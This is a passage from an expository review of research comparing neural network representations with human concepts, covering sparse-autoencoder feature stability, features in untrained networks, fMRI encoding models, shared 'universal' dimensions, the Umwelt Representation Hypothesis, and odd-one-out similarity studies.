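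Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) reply that the instability mostly affects features that matter little. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%. Many features reappeared almost every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few fell in between. Their dictionaries were half the size of the two that Paulo and Belrose compared, and they matched features only by the directions used to reconstruct the layer's activations. These differences may explain part of the gap between 75% and 42%.

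They then removed features of each kind, taking out four times as many unstable ones because those are active less often. Removing the stable features still worsened both the rebuilt representation and GPT-2's next-word predictions far more. The features' labels also differed: "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%. A concept that people would want to teach is more likely to resemble a stable feature.

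The unstable features also had more in common across runs than feature-by-feature matching suggests. Suppose one dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Every cosine between the two sets is 2/3 or −1/3, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7, yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the space covered by one run's unstable features closely approximated the space covered by another's. This is a little less striking than it sounds, because those features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would also overlap heavily.

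This kind of instability doesn't affect a linear head, because the head's input is the original representation, which is the same whichever dictionary we choose. The instability matters when people treat a dictionary as an inventory and check whether it contains their concept.

### Features of networks that learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a well-labelled feature is evidence of learning. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia transformer language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They then automatically labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels.

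In many settings, random networks had similar scores to trained ones, especially among the larger models. A control that replaced each token with fresh random numbers every time it occurred scored near chance, so the random networks' good scores depend on each token being represented the same way each time. A random network scrambles its input, but the same word still produces related activations, from which a dictionary can recover the word. Such a feature comes from the text and the architecture, not from training.

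Their examples also show how the labeller can add meaning. One feature of an untrained network responded to the word "trainers", and its label began "Nouns denoting people who train others", but one of the three passages listed for it advertised running shoes. A feature of another random network responded to the letters "lat" in a newspaper's web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. Its label described nouns and adjectives "found in various contexts", which fits nearly any passage.

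There is similar evidence for images. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) grouped an image network's activations into clusters. They found that the pictures that best matched a cluster looked more alike than those that most strongly activated a single neuron. Clusters had this advantage even in an untrained network.

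Heap and colleagues also found differences between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different words. In trained networks the spread increased from layer to layer, and some features covered many words and still had accurate labels. In random networks, features stayed tied to one word or a few, and the more words a feature covered, the worse its label predicted its activity. Earlier work had found clearer differences. Bricken and colleagues could tell trained from random single-layer networks by their features' label scores, and Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because a useful idea such as a knight fork needn't be rare in the data, whereas most words are.

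If two networks have a feature for the word "trainers", the match may only reflect the text they were given, and two untrained networks might match in the same way. A match is better evidence of a learned concept when the feature responds to many different words that share a meaning, and when the same search finds nothing similar in untrained networks. The neurons that Dravid and colleagues matched meet the second condition as a group. The JavaScript neuron also passed a test against categories that people had assigned independently, which is a stricter check than asking a language model to describe whatever the feature responds to.

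## Comparing networks with brain recordings

Comparing networks with one another can't establish that they resemble people. To compare networks with people more directly, neuroscientists record brain activity while people look at pictures or listen to stories, then check whether a network's representations of the same pictures or stories predict the recordings.

### How an encoding model works

The usual tool is an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from a network's representation. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, used one to compare a language model with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what we see. The method has five steps:

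1. Present stimuli. Eight people each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes over 30 to 40 sessions in a scanner, in most cases three times per photograph. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, recorded the response of every voxel, a cube of brain tissue 1.8 mm across.
2. Extract activations. Five people had written a caption for each photograph. Doerig and colleagues gave the captions to MPNet, a language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers, and averaged the five lists. MPNet received only text, never the photographs.
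3. Fit a regression on part of the data. For each voxel, find 768 weights w and a constant b that bring w · xᵢ + b as close as possible to the voxel's response to photograph i, where xᵢ is the averaged list for its captions. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting.
4. Predict held-out recordings. Doerig and colleagues set aside 515 photographs that all eight people had seen three times, and correlated each voxel's predicted and measured responses to them.
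5. Compare the score with the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how noisy the recordings are.

The ceiling matters because the same photograph produces a somewhat different recording each time. Suppose a voxel's true responses to different photographs have variance S, and each measurement adds random noise with variance N. Averaging m repetitions reduces the noise variance to N/m, so a model that predicted every true response exactly would reach a correlation of

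ceiling = √( S / (S + N/m) )

If the noise variance is three times the signal variance and there are three repetitions, the ceiling is 0.71. A raw correlation of 0.35 is then about half the ceiling.

Ceilings can also be estimated from other people's data. For their RSA comparisons, Doerig and colleagues set the ceiling at the correlation between one person's distances and the average distances of the other seven. A network at this ceiling predicts a person's distances as well as that average does. Their encoding model came close to the agreement between people in every visual region they examined. In some voxels it exceeded that agreement, which is possible because the regression is fitted to each person and the average of the other seven isn't.

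### Why a good fit need not mean a shared code

A regression with 768 weights per voxel can fit brain recordings by ignoring most of what a network represents and rescaling the rest. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) warn that this flexibility can hide important differences between systems, as can averaging scores over large parts of the brain. Very different networks often predict the same recordings about equally well.

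The example of the two doctors shows how little an average correlation may depend on one concept. Suppose a brain region has 100 voxels. Each of the first 99 follows one doctor's report or the other's, and the last responds only when the doctors agree. If the four combinations of reports are equally common, a network that represents only the two reports predicts 99 voxels perfectly and the last no better than chance, so its average correlation is 0.99. A network that also represents agreement scores 1.00. Nobody could detect that difference in noisy recordings, but it determines whether the intended concept is in a linear head's hypothesis set.

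Unusual cases also have little effect on the score. Suppose a voxel responds to animals and stuffed toys, while a network's feature responds only to animals. If the 515 test photographs include 255 animals, 255 other things and five stuffed toys, the feature differs from the voxel on every toy and still correlates with it at 0.98. A high score is therefore evidence that two systems sort typical cases in similar ways, but it gives almost no evidence about where either draws the boundary of a particular concept, which people have to get right when they teach one.

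A network can also predict a brain recording for reasons unrelated to concepts. Speech with more words per second may produce more brain activity, and a language model's activations, summed over a few seconds of speech, also depend on the number of words.

### Captions that predict the visual cortex

Even with these limits, the results of Doerig and colleagues are striking. A model trained only on text predicted brain responses to photographs across most of the higher visual regions. The fitted regression also worked for sentences that were not captions of any photograph. Doerig and colleagues wrote five sentences about people, such as "Some children playing", and five about places, such as "Houses along a street", and used the regression to predict the brain activity each would evoke. The difference in predicted activity between the two sets identified the regions that earlier experiments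 had found to respond to faces and bodies, and those that respond to places. Comparing sentences about food with sentences about people identified the known food regions.

This comes closer to testing particular concepts than an overall score does. But the researchers chose the sentences by hand, without a fixed procedure, and did not correct these maps for the number of voxels tested. People, places and food are also very broad categories, and the comparisons of image and language models had already found the best agreement on broad categories.

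Doerig and colleagues then tested which parts of a caption matter. They compared whole captions with four simpler descriptions of the same photographs: a list of the object categories present, the caption's nouns alone, its verbs alone, and an average of its words processed one at a time. Whole captions matched the brain better in every region tested, except for a tie with nouns in the early visual cortex, so the match depends on more than a list of objects. However, scrambling the words barely changed MPNet's output, with an average correlation of 0.91 between the outputs for scrambled and original captions. The match therefore can't depend much on who is doing what to whom, and it offers little evidence of concepts defined by such relations.

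Two features of the design may have helped the language model, MPNet. First, its developers had trained it further so that different captions of one scene get similar lists of numbers, using captions that included some from the collection that supplied these photographs. Several other sentence models did about as well, so the choice of model is less of a concern. Second, the people in the scanner had to report whether they had seen each photograph before, and they may have silently described the photographs to themselves to remember them. This effect is harder to rule out.

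In the study's last experiment, Doerig and colleagues trained ten image networks to predict from a photograph the 768 numbers representing its caption, and ten identical networks to name the object categories. Both sets were trained on the same photographs, about 48,000 that none of the eight participants had seen. The caption-trained networks matched the higher visual regions better than the category-trained ones. They also beat 13 established models, some trained on hundreds of millions of images, though the difference from one model in one region wasn't significant. Linear heads recovered the object categories about equally well from both kinds of network, but they recovered the caption numbers much better from the caption-trained ones. Training on the richer human description thus preserved the category information and added information that the category labels did not supply.

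### Dimensions that many networks share

If different networks predict brain activity equally well, the predictions may depend on features the networks share. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested this with recordings of the same eight people looking at 872 photographs. They broke each layer of each network into principal components. The first component is the direction along which the layer's activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. They examined more than 200,000 components in total.

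Each dimension d received two scores:

universality(d) = median, over the other networks, of the correlation between d and its best linear prediction from that network

brain similarity(d) = mean, over the eight people, of the correlation between d and its best linear prediction from that person's fMRI responses

The second score reverses the usual encoding model by predicting the network's activations from brain recordings. An ordinary encoding model can score well even when most of the network's content has no counterpart in the brain, because the regression can give that content little weight. In the reversed model, any network dimension without such a counterpart scores near zero.

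Most dimensions did score near zero on both measures. A small minority scored high on both, and the two scores rose together:

| Networks compared | Dimensions | Rank correlation of the two scores | Same, controlling for component rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 copies with different starting weights | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 architectures, same task | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 training tasks, same architecture | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
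| 20 untrained copies | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The last column allows for the fact that components with large variation tend to be both widely shared and easier to predict, which explains about half of the relationship. In the last row, untrained networks gave the strongest correlation of all, because photographs passed through random filters produce some regularities that every such network shares and the brain partly reflects. A strong correlation alone is therefore not evidence of learning. However, the most widely shared dimensions of trained networks had much higher brain similarity than those of untrained ones.

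To find out what the shared dimensions represent, Chen and Bonner took the 100 most universal ones from the second-to-last layer of the networks trained on different tasks. These dimensions grouped photographs into people, sports, animals and food. Their RSA score with the meanings of the photographs' captions was 0.37, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions and 0.05 for the most universal dimensions of untrained networks. So the shared dimensions of trained image networks resemble the way people describe scenes, but the match is far from close.

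Their final result limits what brain similarity can show about any one concept. When they kept only each network's ten, or even five, most universal dimensions and repeated an ordinary RSA with the visual cortex, the scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. Five numbers per photograph can therefore be enough to produce a network's similarity to the brain on this measure. A linear head on five numbers can label some sets of six cases in every possible way, but no set of seven. The concepts people want to teach must mostly depend on the other dimensions, and such a score gives almost no information about those.

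### What people call the shared dimensions

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined the content of shared dimensions in more detail. They gave 162 image models 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and took the activations of each model's second-to-last layer. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Turn the distance between every two photographs into a similarity between 0 and 1, using exp(−distance² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls off.
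2. Give each photograph 50 numbers, none of them negative, so that multiplying two photographs' lists entry by entry and adding up the results approximately reproduces their similarity. Each of the 50 positions is a dimension, and the photographs with the highest numbers on it indicate what it responds to.
3. Pair the 50 dimensions of one model with the 50 of another, one to one, so that paired dimensions rank the photographs as similarly as possible.
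4. Score each dimension by its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

The universality scores of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Two runs of the procedure on the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the highest score was only 64% of that limit.

Crowdworkers then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and judged whether the photographs shared a meaning, a visual appearance, both or neither. They answered "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions. For the most universal, they answered "neither" for only 4% and found a shared meaning in 80%, with or without a shared appearance. Agreement between raters was moderate (0.57 between two halves of the group), but that can't explain a drop from 78% to 4%.

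This is some of the most direct evidence that what networks share consists of human concepts, since people who had no part in training the networks recognised the groupings. The result is somewhat less surprising because the photographs showed 1,854 kinds of object that have names, and at least 64 of the models had trained on ImageNet's human labels. A dimension that groups such photographs by kind is quite likely to have a name too.

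Mahner and colleagues found that a model's architecture, number of parameters and ImageNet accuracy did not significantly predict how universal its dimensions were. The correlation with accuracy was −0.04 across 101 models. This fits badly with the claim that networks converge as they get better, which Huh and colleagues based on a trend among 78 image models. However, the two studies use different measures, and Mahner and colleagues count only the 50 most useful dimensions of each model.

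The training task mattered in one set of 25 networks, which shared an architecture and training pictures but were each trained on a different visual task. Their group averages were between 0.05 and 0.12, well below the median of 0.22 for all 162 models. The networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on low-level tasks such as removing noise had the least universal. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while similar networks trained on varied objects scored about 0.10. Narrow training apparently leaves a network with fewer of the common concepts.

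Models with more universal dimensions better predicted the activity of neurons in two macaque monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects (r = 0.74 across the 162 models). They also better predicted which of three objects people picked as the odd one out in a large collection of human judgements (r = 0.76). When Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a more specific half, the universal half did better on both tests. It predicted the human choice correctly 42% of the time, against 37% for the specific half and 33% for guessing.

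Part of the correlation across models may come from the 25 single-task networks, which all had low universality and probably also predict monkey and human data badly. The comparison within each model avoids this problem, and it shows a reliable but small advantage of five percentage points.

Removing a universal dimension damaged a model's overall arrangement of the photographs no more than removing a specific one, which complicates the idea that a shared core makes up most of a network. Chen and Bonner had found that widely shared components tend to have the most variation, but they counted every component, including thousands of tiny ones, whereas the 50 dimensions here are all fairly important. Both findings can be true, which would mean that a good part of what a network uses to tell objects apart isn't shared with other networks or recognisable to people.

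### Which scores last under stricter controls

Many language studies report that language models predict the brain activity of people listening or reading, but the sharpest doubts about what these prediction scores mean also come from language research. Hadidi and colleagues found that the scores depend heavily on how researchers split the data, how they extract the activations, and whether they control for word rate and word position (cited in Jia, 2026, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*).

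How researchers split the data into training and test sets is the easiest of these problems to underestimate. Brain signals change slowly, so recordings made a second apart are similar. If researchers assign moments to the two sets at random, almost every test moment has close neighbours in the training set. A regression can then predict the test recordings from their rough timing alone, with no information about what the words meant. Holding out whole stretches of a story removes most of this advantage.

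Untrained language models provide a related check. Heap and colleagues showed with random networks that activations can carry the identity of words without any training, and activations also reflect the number of words. If an untrained network predicts brain recordings nearly as well as a trained one, most of the trained network's score comes from the text itself and not from anything the network learned.

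Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied a much stricter set of tests to three collections of recordings. Ten people had watched films and nine had listened to a podcast with electrodes placed in or on the brain, and eleven had listened to stories while sensors outside the head measured magnetic fields. A language model passed only if it met all of these conditions:

- It predicted held-out recordings better than simple variables such as word timing, and better than the best of eight further controls. These included random numbers with the same slow drift, the model's own activations shifted in time, and activations for shuffled words.
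- Its pattern of success across recording sites resembled the pattern by which brain sites predict one another.
- Removing one kind of information from the model, such as how surprising each word is, specifically harmed the matching predictions.
- The effect was large enough relative to the reliability of the brain data, and it recurred across people or sessions.

None of the 146 combinations of dataset, model and setting passed. Many tests would have counted as successes under looser rules. When Jia ignored the eight further controls, predictions beat the simple variables in 196 of 414 tests. The method can detect a real signal, since in the film dataset one recording session predicted another well enough to pass the test of patterns across sites. The same check failed on the podcast data.

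Jia concludes that prediction scores are not enough to establish that models and brains are alike, and describes the result as a limit on the evidence, not a conclusion about all language models. The test is strict because a model must beat the best of eight controls. The best control's score is partly luck, as is the score of the best of many pairs of layers, so a model with a small real advantage over the typical control would often lose. Jia also acknowledges that strict controls can absorb some genuine language-related signal. The models were small by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion adjustable numbers.

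The second study applied looser criteria to the same three datasets, using eight small models. The language model beat the matched controls in 67 of 432 combinations, all in the film and podcast recordings and none in the magnetic ones. But the raw correlations between predicted and measured activity, averaged over each person, were 0.006, 0.003 and −0.0001 in the film, podcast and story datasets, and none differed reliably from zero. Because there was so little correlation for the controls to explain, the two studies don't show that the much higher scores in other work are artefacts. They do show that changing the criteria can raise the number of successes from zero to dozens. Since both studies come from one author and one set of recordings, they count as a single piece of evidence.

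### Shared word meanings without a shared computation

Even if the scores are real, they may come from something simpler than a brain and a language model processing language in the same way. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers who each listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in their own language for a little over an hour and a half. They averaged the recordings within 416 brain regions and predicted the averages from BERT, a language model whose list of numbers for a word depends on the surrounding words, and from FastText, which gives a word the same list wherever it occurs.

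BERT's representations predicted activity in a wide network of brain regions, and the network was largely the same for all three languages. Three popular explanations fit the results poorly. If a model's layers mirrored successive stages of processing in the brain, different layers should best predict different regions, but the map of well-predicted regions hardly changed from layer to layer. If the brain score came from understanding words in context, BERT should clearly beat FastText, but it didn't do so consistently, though it explained some activity that FastText missed. And neither how improbable the model rated each word nor the effective dimensionality of its representations rose and fell across layers as the brain score did. Yang and colleagues think the score mostly reflects information about word meanings that stays stable across layers.

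This is disappointing for neuroscientists who hope to learn how the brain computes, but it matters less for teaching concepts, because a linear head can use a readable concept however the network computed it. A network and a person could recognize dogs in different ways and still agree about every dog. However, word meanings are the easiest part. If a fixed list of numbers for each word predicts brain recordings about as well as a representation that includes context, then the brain score is poor evidence that a network has learned concepts that depend on how words combine, such as "a promise that the speaker didn't intend to keep".

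Doerig and colleagues found the opposite, with whole captions clearly beating averages of separate words. But their participants looked at pictures, and their model was built to summarise sentences. Averaging over 416 large regions may also have hidden differences that single voxels would reveal. The two results agree that word order either contributes little or has not yet been shown to contribute.

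### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Most of this evidence comes from networks that learned from human photographs and human text. Bosch and colleagues argue that this explains why the networks resemble human brains. Under the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, a system's representations depend on its surroundings, senses, goals, possible actions and resources, and two systems resemble each other to the extent that these overlap. *Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't. A network's architecture, training data and training objective determine its Umwelt.

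Bosch and colleagues contrast the Umwelt view with what they call Universality, the view that all capable systems approach one best representation of reality. They consider the Platonic Representation Hypothesis the best example of Universality. Under Universality, a representation that only some systems have is a mistake or noise, and it should fade as systems improve. Under the Umwelt view, many differences are lasting adaptations to different needs, and they should follow a pattern.

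Their evidence for a pattern comes from three comparisons:

- Between species, mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor to our three, and migrating birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. Even species that share an environment represent it differently.
- Between people, brain responses differ with experience. Learning to read, or a childhood spent with Pokémon, can produce regions specialised for written words or for the characters.
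- Between people and networks, standard image networks rely more on texture and people more on overall shape. Networks also rarely reach the noise ceiling, which means that people share something that the networks lack.

The comparison between species makes the strongest case against convergence, but it is the least relevant to networks that train on human data. Defenders of convergence can reply, as they do about natural abstractions, that a bee is too limited a learner to count as a counterexample. Bosch and colleagues expect that a bee with more brain capacity and more data would still not have human representations, because its body and goals would be the same. They also consider a single enormous model that combines every Umwelt, and predict that only parts of it would match any one species.

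The hypothesis risks explaining any result, because any resemblance can count as overlap and any difference as a lack of it, unless someone measures the overlap beforehand. Bosch and colleagues propose to do roughly that by training models with far more varied data, architectures and goals than researchers have used so far, and mapping which models cluster with people and which with other animals. Existing results are mixed. In a preliminary analysis, Chen and Bonner found that networks trained on separate collections of objects, scenes, faces and places still shared a set of dimensions, and that these were the most brain-like. That looks like convergence despite different data, but all the collections were photographs that people took. Mahner and colleagues' face-trained network had the least in common with other models, as the Umwelt view would predict.

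The dimensions that crowdworkers couldn't name may be noise, as Universality implies, or they may reflect regularities that a network uses but people don't notice. In the second case, human judgment is the wrong test of whether the dimensions are meaningful.

Bosch and colleagues caution that the photographs used both by Doerig and colleagues and by Chen and Bonner fall into relatively few clusters of meaning, and that the people in the scanner kept their eyes fixed on the centre of each picture. Networks that predict the brain well on natural scenes have failed on synthetic images unlike their training data, which matches the concern about stuffed toys.

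People's representations also differ with language, culture and experience. A network that matches the average of eight people in a scanner may therefore not match the particular people whose concept it is supposed to learn.

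## Comparing networks with human judgements of similarity and category

Thousands of people will compare pictures online for a small payment, whereas few will lie in a scanner for 30 sessions, so psychologists have collected millions of judgements about which things are alike. These judgements are also closer to the practical problem than brain recordings, because people who label examples for a network make much the same kind of judgement.

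### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at three things, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car, and picks the one least like the other two, which is the same as picking the most similar pair. Nobody tells the person what kind of similarity counts, so the third object supplies the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine have more in common.

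Most studies use THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects, which allows about 1.06 billion different triplets. More than 12,000 people have together given 4.7 million usable answers, or 0.44% of the total. That is enough if a few properties explain most of the answers. The standard method assumes this and finds the properties as follows:

1. Give each object a list of numbers, none of them negative. Each position in the list is a dimension.
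2. Define the similarity S of two objects as the dot product of their lists.
3. For objects a, b and c, set the probability that people choose a and b as the most similar pair to exp(S_ab) / ( exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc) ).
4. Adjust all the numbers to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes most numbers to zero. Drop the dimensions that hardly matter.

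Here is an invented example with three dimensions:

| Object | Food | Drink | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| tomato | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| milk | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| wine | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

For tomato, milk and table, the similarity of tomato and milk is 1.5 and that of the other two pairs is 0, so table is the odd one out with 69% probability. If wine replaces table, the similarity of milk and wine is 2.75, and tomato becomes the odd one out with 70% probability.

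After the method produces its dimensions, people name them by looking at the objects with the highest numbers on each one. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists labels for 66 dimensions derived from human answers, including "animal-related", "red", "valuable or precious" and "feminine (stereotypical)". Some labels join two ideas, such as "wood-related or brown", because the objects in the collection don't separate them.

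People often disagree about triplets, which limits how well any model can predict their answers. Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated this limit, the noise ceiling, at 67%. Predictions from the human dimensions match about 64% of answers, compared with 33% for guessing.

### Dimensions in the answers of language models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave two models the same 4.7 million triplets. GPT-3.5 received a short written description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. Du and colleagues then fitted dimensions to each model's answers and kept 66 per model to match the human set.

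Most of these dimensions made sense to people. One label was enough to explain 60 of the 66 for GPT-3.5 and 57 for Gemini, compared with 62 for the human set. Dimensions fitted to random representations made no sense, so the method alone doesn't produce meaningful dimensions. A simple classifier that used only GPT-3.5's dimensions sorted 83% of objects correctly into 18 categories. Accuracy was 78% with Gemini's dimensions and 87% with the human ones, compared with about 10% by chance.

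The match with individual human dimensions was looser. Each model had 66 dimensions, of which 31 for GPT-3.5 and 42 for Gemini correlated above 0.4 with some human dimension, but a correlation of 0.4 means one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. GPT-3.5 had no dimension for red, white or black, and it split some broad human categories, for example into fruits and vegetables or wild animals and livestock. Gemini's dimensions covered shape and crowding better, but it still had none for specific colours.

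Other studies of models trained on text found a similar gap. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that concepts derived from language models diverged from human odd-one-out answers on visually grounded dimensions. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared language models with people on about 4,400 word concepts and found that the models were weaker on features tied to the senses and movement. A text-only model may therefore be a poor place to look for a concept that people learn by seeing or doing, even if the model writes fluently about it.

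Human-like answers are also better evidence that a model has the information somewhere than that a linear head can read it, because an answer depends on all the model's layers and could reflect what people usually write about such objects. Du and colleagues compared answers with internal representations in models whose activations they could inspect. For Qwen2-VL, which takes pictures, similarities based on its answers correlated with human similarities at 0.70, but those based on its image representations correlated at only 0.42. Some of this difference may arise because the image representations came from the visual part of the model, before its language part had processed the picture. For Llama 3.1, which takes text, the correlations were 0.51 for answers and 0.49 for representations.

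### The same label, a different boundary

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, avoided this problem by computing the network's choices directly from its representation. They took the 4,096 numbers in the second-to-last layer of VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For any three photographs, they treated the pair with the largest dot product as the most similar. They computed 20 million such choices for 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects, then fitted dimensions to these choices and to the human answers.

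There were 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people, and the two sets of similarities correlated at 0.55. Two raters who did not know which dimensions came from people judged whether each was semantic (about what a thing is or is for), visual, or a mixture. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, while a much larger share of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same bias. It was smaller in CLIP, which learned from captions as well as pictures.

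A linear head can ignore visual dimensions it doesn't need, so this bias isn't necessarily a problem for teaching concepts. A more serious problem is that some dimensions that looked human differed from their human counterparts. Mahner and colleagues tested the labels by mapping the parts of a picture that drove each dimension, generating new pictures that maximised it, and changing colours, shapes and backgrounds to see whether it responded as expected. The results largely supported the labels. But when they compared the network's "animal" dimension with the human one, the network's was very low for some pictures of animals and high for cages and mesh. A "string" dimension also included things that weren't string.

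In both cases, the pictures that scored highest on the network's dimension looked much like those that scored highest on the human one. Labels based on the highest-scoring examples can therefore look right even when the network's boundary is in a different place. VGG-16 also often made the same choice as people for different reasons. A linear head on all 4,096 numbers might find a better boundary for "animal" than this one dimension, but we can't infer that from the dimension's label.

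A network's mistakes also show how it groups things. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) compare a classifier's uncertainty with a hierarchy written by people. Suppose a classifier shown a rose gives 40% to poppy, 35% to tulip, 5% to rose and 20% to things that aren't flowers. Its answer is wrong, but it gives flowers 80% in total, so the mistake fits the human category. They found that most mistakes of an image classifier with 100 categories did not fit the hierarchy. The network tended to group things by visual properties such as colour, whereas the hierarchy groups them by biology and use.

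### Training towards human similarity

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, compared the odd-one-out choices of a wide range of image networks with those of people. A network's agreement with people was almost unrelated to its ImageNet accuracy (r = 0.099) or its number of parameters, and networks with different architectures scored about the same when they shared a training objective. The objective and the training data mattered much more.

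Muttenthaler and colleagues then learned a linear map from some of the human answers and tested it on new objects. The map brought every kind of network closer to people. The best networks, trained on pictures with text or on a very large labelled collection, reached 60% to 61.5%, compared with 64% for the human dimensions and a ceiling of 67%. Their results differed little even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so the researchers suspect that more data alone won't close the gap.

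The result also depended on the concept. Most networks' representations predicted the most important human dimensions well, with an R² above 0.7, but the fit declined for less important ones. Food and animals were easy to recover, while sports equipment and royal objects were hard, especially for networks trained only on ImageNet.

A follow-up study tried to train the missing structure into networks. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used this procedure:

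1. Take a large image model and fit an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) that makes its similarities reproduce the human answers for THINGS, including how uncertain people were. This model is the teacher.
2. Sort about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures into 500 clusters according to the teacher's representation.
3. Draw ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and let the teacher assign a probability to each possible choice.
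4. Train other image models further until their similarities give roughly the same probabilities.

To test the models, they collected new human answers for three kinds of triplet:

| Triplet | Agreement with people before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three items from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two items from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

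The models can exceed the agreement among people because their target is the majority answer, which is more predictable than any one person's.

Before the extra training, the networks recognised category boundaries well and did worst on relations between very different categories. One standard classifier scored 36% on these, barely better than guessing. It placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of their texture, colour or background. This fits the comparisons of image and language models, where the two kinds of model seemed to agree least about where individual photographs belong relative to other categories. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which take both pictures and text, did about as well as the better image models or slightly better, but much worse than the models with the extra training.

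The extra training also often made classifiers more accurate. With only one labelled picture per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and for one model it rose 2.7-fold on a collection of pet photographs. Accuracy also improved when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them.

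If the teacher's map is invertible, a linear head can express exactly the same rules as before, and the map changes only how easily training reaches each rule from a few labels. In the bound that Wilson uses, the map gives some human categories more weight in advance. The other models changed in more complicated ways, so their hypothesis sets may have changed too. Even so, the gains suggest that human judgements of one set of objects can move other human categories closer to the centre of a network's effective hypothesis set, at least for nameable objects in photographs.

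The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. Before the extra training, it was almost unrelated to how long people took to answer triplets from very different categories (rank correlations from −0.01 to 0.18). Afterwards the correlations were about 0.5. That could help a system that selects cases for people to label, because it would be uncertain about more of the cases that people find hard. It wouldn't help with cases that people find easy but the system gets wrong, such as the scan on which both doctors report a tumour.

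### Typical and untypical members

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin is a very typical bird, and a squash is a less typical fruit than an orange. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) turned three classic studies of this kind into a dataset of 1,049 items in 34 categories and compared it with the representations of more than 40 language models.

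They first grouped each model's word representations into as many clusters as there were human categories, using k-means, a method for minimizing the spread within each cluster. They scored the match by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The average was about 0.45 for the lists of numbers that models assign to words before processing any context, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed list, came close to the best scores of modern models. Broad human categories therefore seem to be recoverable from simple patterns of word co-occurrence.

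Most models agreed only weakly with people about typicality, with a rank correlation below 0.2 between the model's scores and people's ratings. However, the correlations that Shani and colleagues highlight come from the context-free lists, so they provide little evidence about the later layers, where a model has combined a word with its surroundings.

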